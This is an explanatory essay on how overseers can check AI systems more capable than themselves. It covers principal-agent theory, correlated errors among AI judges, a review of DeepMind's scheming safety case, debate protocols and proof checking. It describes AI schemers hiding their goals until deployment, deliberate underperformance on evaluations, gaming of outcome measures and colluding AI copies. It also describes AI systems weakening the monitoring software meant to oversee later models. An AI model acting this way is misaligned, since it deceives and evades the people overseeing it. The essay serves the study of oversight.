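A limit can also lie well above anything people have achieved. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein shape prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40 per cent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. Earlier researchers were already using computers, so even people with tools had been far below the limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint that draws on research into human expertise, also concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve considerably on people.

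Bottlenecks may slow a capable system without cancelling its advantage. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those are trials in patients. Instant thinking would only cut the total to six years. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that could pick the successful ones in advance might get several times as many useful drugs from the same number of trials. Each drug would still spend six years in trials, which gives a regulator time to examine it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits like these, which lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

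Greater capability adds the most power where a system can act fast, see at once whether it has succeeded, and try again easily. Examples are board games, proving theorems, finding flaws in software, and betting against careless people until their money runs out. Short written conversations probably belong on this list, since the AI's lead over skilled persuaders was large at full speed. Greater capability adds little to weather forecasts more than about two weeks ahead, and perhaps little to forecasts of elections so close that every good forecaster calls them a toss-up. In medicine, engineering and politics, a better plan can help a great deal, but carrying it out takes patients, factories or allies, all of which an overseer can watch.

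## How institutions oversee experts, and which safeguards may fail against AI

An overseer may be able to watch the patients, factories or allies that a plan depends on and still be unable to tell whether the plan is going wrong. Institutions have long had this problem, because the people they hire usually know more about the job than the people who hire them.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the party who delegates a task the *principal* and the party who carries it out the *agent*. When a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak, she is the principal and he is the agent. She wants a sound roof at a low price, he would like to do less work for more money, and only he has been on the roof. The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the principal when their interests differ and the principal sees and knows less. Both conditions matter, because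 the roofer's extra knowledge would do her no harm if he wanted exactly what she wanted, and she could refuse to pay for bad work if she could see everything he did.

An *agency rent* is what an agent gains because the principal can't see everything, such as four hours' pay for three hours' work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses a broader term, *agency loss*, for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what happens. It applies the term to AI agents that hide their goals from people or other AI agents that give them work.

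A contract can't solve the problem on its own, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. A roofer's contract, for example, may not mention a rotten beam he finds after starting work. Between people, custom, courts and ordinary decency fill many of these gaps. Instructions to an AI system also have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the economics of incomplete contracts could help researchers address them.

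Institutions therefore rely on further safeguards. Six of the most common are peer review, hiring tests and track records, judging by outcomes, penalties, the division of expertise and power, and time to review before anyone acts.

### Review by peers

A hospital board that asks one surgeon to review another's work needs a reviewer of similar ability who will be honest and doesn't share the other surgeon's mistakes. Human experts sometimes make the same mistakes. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid rather than bacteria, so a patient who consulted three of them would probably have received the same wrong explanation from each.

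An AI system far more capable than any person can have only other AI systems as peers, so it matters a great deal whether those systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of faults will get past all three. But if half of each judge's misses are faults that none of the three can see, about 5 per cent will get past all three, or fifty times as many.

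Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far AI models share mistakes. Accurate models agree often just by chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. An existing measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

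If the two models actually agreed in this sense on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always fail on the same questions score 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence in each answer.

They then had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model only 41. Across the nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble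 accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The tests were multiple-choice, the models are now old, and the results show only a correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also reports that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying design.

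*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in more recent systems. It compares ordinary language models with "decision models", a different kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and errors stayed correlated in vendors' higher-tier products. However, the comparison included only two decision models, and it counted departures from human raters' grades as errors, so the AI judges may not have been wrong where the raters disagreed among themselves.

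An institution can still get some benefit from AI peer review by choosing judges whose mistakes differ. But it can measure that difference only on questions that people can grade, and would have to hope that the difference carries over to questions they can't.

### Hiring tests and track records

Employers who can't judge an expert's daily work can set a test before hiring, or ask how the last job went. They assume that an applicant can't easily fake the result and will behave much the same after getting the job.

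Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, imagines an employer for whom both assumptions fail. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire a grown-up to run the company, manage the fortune, and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where to live and when to see the dentist. The child gets no CVs or references and has to rely on an interview or work trial they design themselves.

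So much money attracts many applicants. Some are *Saints*, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. *Sycophants* will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the child's instructions. *Schemers* want control of the company for their own purposes.

An eight-year-old can't tell which business plan is best, so the child can't reliably choose an applicant by asking them all to explain their plans and picking the one that makes most sense. A Sycophant might sincerely carry out a terrible plan that sounded good, and a Schemer would say whatever got them the job.

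The child could instead show how they would make each decision, then hire the adult whose decisions were most similar. A Sycophant who always did what an eight-year-old would do would probably ruin the company. A Schemer could imitate the child until the contract was signed.

Finally, the child could let several adults run everything for a while and keep the one who made the most money or made the child happiest. This assumes that none of them could seize control during the trial. A Saint might do well, but so might a Sycophant who ignored the long-term consequences or a Schemer who was waiting to be hired. By the time the child is old enough to see the mistake, they may not have the money or power to correct it.

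In Cotra's analogy, the child is a person training a powerful AI model, and the hiring process is training, which searches for a model that performs well. Any of the three types could perform well. Her example of a Schemer is a model trained to design drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it realizes that it is in training and that its trainers would remove this motive if they noticed it. It then behaves as they hope until they release it.

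Cotra says this is "not a perfect analogy". The child has nobody to help and has to hand over everything at once, whereas developers can begin with small tasks and limit what a model can reach. They can also run the same model thousands of times, read its written reasoning, retrain it, and get help from scientists, outside reviewers and older AI systems. Cotra reports that some optimists object that the three types are too human, because models may have no long-term goals and may act more like tools or out of habit. But the analogy is too reassuring in one respect, because the child will grow up and be able to judge the company's managers, while people may never catch up with an AI system far ahead of them.

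Real tests have some of the same weaknesses. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that argument by six people, who each worked on it about a day a week for three months.

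DeepMind had used 11 tests of *situational awareness*, meaning whether the model understood and used facts about its own circumstances. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests, because nine of the 11 tested much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would also have got the same result as one that didn't understand. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might do badly on purpose, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling this out.

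Barrett and colleagues consider the results to be moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviors tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. They note that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure, and the system would have to behave the same way in use as in tests. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or published it as exploratory research, which would hardly need to meet such a standard.

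A track record avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it may not predict performance elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first month, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, with improved models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

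A surgeon who moves to a new hospital might also do worse for a while, but probably wouldn't lose basic judgment. Developers also update their models often, so a good record may belong to a version no longer in use.

### Judging by outcomes

A homeowner who knows nothing about roofing can still tell whether her roof leaks. Similarly, an overseer can judge an expert by outcomes and ignore how the expert works, if the outcome appears soon enough to act on and the expert can't manipulate the measurement.

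People have long found ways around such measurements. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. The market sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learned to mix just enough good grain into a poorer lot to earn it a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

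Banks did something similar before 2008 with mortgage securities, which were bundles of home loans that rating agencies graded for risk. The banks paid for the ratings and knew roughly how the agencies' models worked, so they could assemble bundles that barely qualified for the top grade. The agencies later downgraded many of them. Neither case required a large capability gap. The farmers understood grain and the agencies employed financial experts, but the other side knew the grading standard and could choose what would just meet it.

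A more capable agent would probably find more ways to do this. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that puts its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. In a more extreme example, a model that earns approval for developing vaccines fast secretly releases diseases it already understands, because it can develop vaccines against those quickly. If people discovered this and penalized the model, it might learn to stop, or it might only learn to hide the evidence better.

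Outcomes remain useful when somebody outside the system's reach records them. A hospital board can get its death rates from the public register instead of from the surgeons' notes. Outcomes help much less with a nuclear waste store, because it might look safe for a century before it leaked.

### Penalties

An agent who can cheat without the principal noticing may still be afraid of getting caught. If an agent cares only about the average result, a penalty deters cheating when

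gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 100, the chance of detection has to be above 10 per cent to deter it. This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if caught. If the overseer can take the gain back, a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough.

As the capability gap grows, the overseer will probably catch a smaller share of cheating. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the figures change as follows.

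| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cheat's average profit | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 | −40 | Over 20 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 0 | Over 100 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 5 | Over 200 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 9 | Over 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | 9.9 | Over 10,000 |

Each time the chance of detection halves, the penalty has to double. Penalties have a limit, because institutions can't fine people more than they own or imprison them for longer than they live. If the chance of detection is zero, no penalty will work. The overseer can also reduce the gain from cheating by giving the agent access to less. If the gain falls from 10 to 1, a 1 per cent chance of detection is almost enough again, even though the overseer is no better at detecting cheating.

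It is less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI system, which has no salary, reputation or freedom in the usual sense. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, suggest that computing power could replace wages in economists' models, since an AI system needs it to run. Taking computing power away would then be a penalty, but only for a system that wanted it. Similarly, the threat of shutdown doesn't deter a system that doesn't care whether it keeps running, though such a system also has less reason to resist being switched off.

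Cotra's drug-designing Schemer wants to keep its interest in physics, so retraining would be a penalty for it. The threat of retraining might make it behave well, but would also give it a reason to hide its motive. Retraining has an advantage over most human punishments because it might remove the motive altogether, whereas a court that imprisons an embezzler can't edit his wish for money. Developers still have to detect the problem first, and then find out whether retraining removed the motive or only the signs of it.

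Governments can also penalise the company that built the system. The threat of losing money and reputation gives the company a reason to look harder for problems, but it doesn't help with problems that nobody there is able to detect.

### Division of expertise and power

Institutions rarely let one person plan, approve and carry out a project. In a well-run company, different people order goods and pay for them, so a thief needs an accomplice. Rival organisations can also check one another. Farrell and Shalizi point out that the US Navy has its own aircraft. If the Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy may have the expertise to recognise it and an incentive to tell its allies in Congress.

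These arrangements assume that the parties have different interests and that conspiring is difficult or risky. Both assumptions may fail when copies of one AI model do both jobs. Even without conspiring, one copy might approve another's mistake because it would have made the same one.

According to Cotra, optimists think developers could reward AI models for reporting one another's bad behavior. Pessimists expect most powerful models to be Schemers, which would care little about the reward and would gain more by cooperating with each other once they were collectively stronger than people. The optimists' plan could work even if only a few models valued the reward, but the overseer would still have to tell true reports from false ones.

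A division of labour can also erode over time. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems may help write the monitoring and logging software later used to oversee AI. A misbehaving system could then weaken the safeguards meant to catch its successor.

Dividing power works better than dividing expertise against a very capable AI system, because limits on its permissions don't depend on anyone knowing more than the system does. A system that can draft a bank transfer but can't send it won't gain that ability by learning more about banking. It would have to find a flaw in the bank's software or persuade the person who sends transfers. Either is possible, but the overseer knows to guard against both.

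Dividing responsibility among several companies can make oversight worse. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. One company may train a model, another build an agent from it, and a third deploy the agent. Each company knows things the others need, and it can be unclear who should have stopped a failure.

### Time to review before acting

Some institutions review work before it takes effect. For example, a newspaper's lawyer reads a risky article before it goes to print, and a planning officer reviews the drawings before construction starts. This kind of review works if the reviewer can understand the material and finish before the harm happens, or if somebody can undo the action afterwards.

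Ordinary software has already done serious damage before people had time to step in. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both errors had got past the companies' normal controls. CrowdStrike would probably have found the fault with little disruption if it had first released the update to a few hundred computers.

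The speed and volume of AI output make review harder to finish. Barrett and colleagues add that people tend to trust automated advice too much and to ignore alarms that go off too often. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. Reviewers also tend to check less carefully as a system builds a good record, and companies that want faster results have a reason to remove approval steps.

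Overseers can protect this safeguard by making the system wait, as a drug regulator does with manufacturers. But the delay helps only if the reviewer eventually understands the proposal or can try it safely on a small scale.

### Whether an AI system is like an employee

DeepMind's safety case relied heavily on comparing AI systems with employees. One premise was that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind argued that ordinary company oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employers, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled people to do severe harm.

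Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind supported this premise with little more than a short paragraph. The argument requires that ordinary oversight was good enough in the past, that companies watch AI systems at least as closely as employees, and that AI systems and employees are similar enough for the comparison to hold. The reviewers thought DeepMind had established none of these.

The reviewers cite three cases of differing strength against the claim about the past: Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and the French bank Société Générale. Knight Capital's loss falls short of their threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but it was an accident. It shows that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but not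 that an employee could get one through on purpose.

The closest parallel is Société Générale, where the trader Jérôme Kerviel took enormous unauthorised positions and hid them behind fictitious trades. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed the positions in January 2008. His managers were finance professionals, so the capability gap between him and them was modest at most. But he had previously worked in the department that processed trades, and he knew how the controls worked. An AI system that had helped to write a company's monitoring software would have the same advantage.

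DeepMind had itself listed several reasons for doubt about the other two requirements. A company may oversee AI systems less strictly than employees to save money. AI systems act faster, have more opportunities to cause harm, and may be so good at programming that the people checking their code can't follow it. The reviewers add that many copies of a system can fail in the same way at the same time.

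Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the natural bias of people arguing for their own product. They had little contact with DeepMind. Their review shows that the argument was incomplete, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Whether cleverer agents are harder to manage

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who expect AI to be a uniquely troublesome agent haven't made their case. He was replying to Paul Christiano, who had described how people might lose control gradually. Christiano pointed out that a system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants. He feared that society would increasingly pursue what machines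 can measure, and that some systems would seek influence for themselves until people could no longer take it back.

Hanson expects a principal's losses to an agent to grow roughly in line with the value of the agent's work. Suppose an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10 through imperfect control, keeping 90. If a better agent produced 1,000 and the principal lost 100, the principal would keep 900. The principal would be worse off with the better agent only if that agent wasted or kept more than 910. Hanson knows of nothing in the large economic literature on agents that supports losses on that scale.

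Hanson lists things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. Researchers have not found that cleverer agents are worse if everything else stays the same. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are typically modest. Hanson also imagines a rich twelve-year-old heir, who might be a king or queen. He sees no obvious reason why the child would do worse on average with more capable candidates, and he suspects the child would do better.

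But other things might not stay the same. An AI system far ahead of people could hide more from them, and its copies could probably coordinate more easily than human employees. Both factors are on Hanson's list, and both would tend to make the system harder to manage. A third factor on the list, how easily workers can be replaced, would tend to make it easier to manage, because copies are easy to replace. Hanson's child monarch would also have had rival nobles, about as capable as the regent, watching for any abuse.

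In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that the economists' results depend on institutions or rivals that keep agents in check. He argues that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. He doesn't think we can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

Carlier and Davidson searched the principal-agent literature, consulted several economists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most of the models, the principal understands the situation perfectly and knows every action the agent could take. An agent in these models may be infinitely clever, as Hanson says, but the principal usually is too, so there is no capability gap. The models also assume that courts enforce every contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is less of a problem than Armstrong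 does, because people would soon stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. One commenter doubted that people would notice the problem that quickly.

Carlier and Davidson also think Hanson misread Christiano, who told them that he doesn't expect unusually high agency rents. On his account, AI systems might earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer. Economists who study agency measure what she gains from the job but don't measure how she later uses those gains.

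Hanson answered in the comments that people make this kind of complaint about every theory, because every model leaves something out. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if this caused large losses, economists would have had good reason to model it. He repeated that the burden of argument lies with people who say AI is radically different. Carlier and Davidson replied that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to unawareness on a very different scale.

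Hanson is right that somebody has to show why AI would break the usual pattern. But models in which both sides reason perfectly are poor evidence about what happens when one side reasons far better. Carlier and Davidson suggest also studying military security, since guards have sometimes killed the kings they were protecting. Those guards could do so because they were armed and close to the king, even though they were no cleverer than he was.

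### Markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi reject the picture of AI as a single cunning employee. With two colleagues, they had already argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models are a way for people to use information that others have gathered. They compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which process far more information than any individual could. People have often talked about markets and states as if these had minds of their own, and those who lost out have found them monstrous, but people have learned to govern both to some extent. No central banker understands a whole economy, for example, but central banks try to steer it using a few figures such as inflation.

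Farrell and Shalizi also think the principal-agent problem is only part of what makes bureaucracies frustrating. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between helping unemployed people immediately and stimulating the wider economy. Even an obedient and brilliant agent could not have resolved that conflict, because nobody had agreed how to weigh the two goals.

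They expect AI to create new contests over information rather than give either side total control. If senior officials use AI to assess their subordinates, the subordinates will write documents that lead the AI to produce flattering reports. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than supporters hope or critics fear.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies shows that overseers have never needed to understand everything. But some of the safeguards may not carry over to AI, because markets and bureaucracies consist of people who can refuse an order, leak a document or testify in court. When such people are too frightened to tell the truth, the results can be terrible. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

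Farrell and Shalizi worry that current AI systems may also be poor at noticing when something is wrong. A human official who meets an unusual case can reconsider what the policy is for, while an algorithm may apply its usual rule with misplaced confidence. They expect every statistical model to have some version of this weakness. A far more capable system might notice many more unusual cases than an official, but an overseer would learn about them only if the system reported them.

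## When a weaker checker can verify a stronger prover

Some claims are much easier to check than to work out, so an overseer doesn't have to take every report from a more capable system on trust. Wei gives the example of a sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Solving a hard one can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two, however capable the solver was, by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

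Checking an answer can be vastly easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and giving somebody only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding such a proof is sometimes far harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this, and the size of the difference is uncertain. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any program could solve certain NP problems. If the disproof is right, finding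 solutions to these problems is easier than experts had assumed, though it could still be far harder than checking them.

A claim that a sudoku has no solution is harder to check, because there is no finished grid to look at. The solver could list every possibility they ruled out, but the checker would have to go through the whole list. Overseers often face claims of this form, such as "this design has no dangerous flaw".

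### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described *interactive proofs*, in which a checker asks a prover questions chosen partly at random. The checker doesn't trust the prover, which can be far more powerful than the checker. A standard example, due to Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, tests a claim that two things are different.

A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they have the same pattern of lines and differ only in the names of their points. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by listing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. If the prover claims that they are not isomorphic, it has no such list to show. The checker could try every way of pairing the points, but two graphs of 50 points can be paired in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

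The checker can test the claim like this instead:

1. Toss a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs.
2. Shuffle the names of its points at random and send the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which of the two graphs it came from.
4. Repeat with a new coin toss and a new shuffle, and reject the claim if the prover ever answers wrongly.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one it has received. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess.

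chance that a false claim survives *n* rounds = (1/2)ⁿ

For 20 rounds, this is 1 in 1,048,576.

That figure doesn't depend on how capable the prover is. When the two graphs are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so even a more capable prover can only guess. The checker can also be almost certain of the result without understanding how the prover tells the graphs apart, whereas a 10th-century householder couldn't tell from a blueprint that an air conditioner would work.

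The method relies on the coin toss staying secret. A prover that had broken into the checker's computer and could see each toss could pass every round with a false claim.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the questions a fast checker can settle by questioning an untrusted prover are the same ones a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists call the first class *IP* and the second *PSPACE*, and write the result as IP = PSPACE. A computer might need longer than the age of the universe to answer one of these questions, but a fast checker could verify the answer in a fairly short conversation with the prover, with only a tiny chance of being fooled.

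This theorem is the strongest theoretical reason to think that oversight can work despite a large capability gap. But it assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that any real system could find the answers or carry out its side of the conversation. It also applies only to questions with an exact definition, such as whether two graphs are different, and not to questions such as whether a chemical plant is safe enough for the town.

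### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to apply similar ideas to questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which has argued better. The developers train both systems to win, hoping that telling the truth will be the best strategy because an equally capable opponent will point out a lie.

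*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and the other looks for faults. The second system might claim that a function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function step by step, and the second objects to one step, which uses code from a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the program.

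The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if another AI model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

Debate can narrow down an argument quickly. Suppose a system claims to have done a million-step calculation correctly. Its opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

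*AI safety via debate* compares the questions a judge can settle with different kinds of help. A judge working quickly and alone can settle questions in P, the class that a computer can solve quickly. A judge who is given a proposed solution to check can settle questions in NP. A judge who watches a debate with many rounds can settle questions in PSPACE, as with interactive proofs, provided that both debaters play perfectly. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The judge wouldn't have to be good at Go, since the debaters could play the game out and leave the judge to count the final score.

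No real system plays perfectly, though. The opponent in the million-step calculation could find the mistake in 20 rounds only because it always chose the right half.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both debaters and argued about physics questions. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For debates between AI systems, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, which is impossible with a person. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

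They had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have recovered. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors, and uses a quick test to show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it has none, arguing in two parts that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it.

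At least one part of the dishonest debater's argument must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Almost all of these claims are true. A judge who checked 1,000 random steps of a million-step argument with one flaw would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

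Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument is visibly much simpler. They are more worried about the physics questions, where they could construct false arguments that looked just like honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this claim to support the answer, then repeats the process. After ten such claims, assuming they are independent, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are true. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which, so even their private notes wouldn't reveal the flaw.

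A judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments are often long too. If an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to be right, a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each step can be only about 37 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.99¹⁰⁰). Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step. For example, an experienced surgeon may rely on having seen hundreds of similar cases, and can't turn that experience into a short chain of reasoning for a hospital board.

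They conclude that debate can still help people verify arguments too large to read, provided the arguments are either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change the conclusion. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward when she correctly identifies a mistake in Bob's estimates.

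Suppose Alice presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is only 10 points too low. If she does the same with that claim, his figure in the next round is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument, and Bob doesn't need to find the false claim.

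Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win and that an honest estimator can hold off a dishonest prover, but the first half of this result has two conditions. Alice has to be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises. Her argument also has to be *stable*, which means roughly that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

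chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim is wrong

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to be lost. If each of the eight has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20 per cent, no matter how the errors are related, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs 12 claims to all be true, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 60 per cent, so ρ is 12.

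When an argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though she is right. The overseer then rejects a true answer but doesn't accept a false one. This is a sensible way to fail when the overseer is deciding whether to release a new system, since the old one stays in use. It is less helpful in an emergency, when rejecting a good plan can also do harm.

The guarantee may also be impractical. The honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim into smaller ones. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, the guarantee is only 1/4,096, which could easily get lost in the noise of training. Bob's calculation also grows with the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten. These limits come from the proof, so a practical version might do better. But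 the proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and developers would still have to find one by training.

The theorem also assumes that the human judge's decision at the last step is correct, but people can make mistakes even in short proofs. An earlier version of the paper, for example, defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false as stated. Three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake.

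### Mathematics that a computer checks

One false step can ruin an ordinary mathematical proof. Mathematicians can guard against this by having a computer check every step. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the *kernel* checks that it does. The kernel contains far less mathematical knowledge than the person or AI system that wrote the proof, so it is an example of a weak checker verifying a much stronger prover.

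In August 2026, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years (Quartz, 2026). Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, but none of these proofs contained it. On 6 October, OpenAI published a larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, or the equivalent. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. A person who read one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read them all.

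When the kernel accepts a proof with no missing steps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. The result doesn't depend on the prover's honesty or on anyone understanding the proof. The remaining risks, such as a bug in the kernel, are small and don't grow with the length of the proof.

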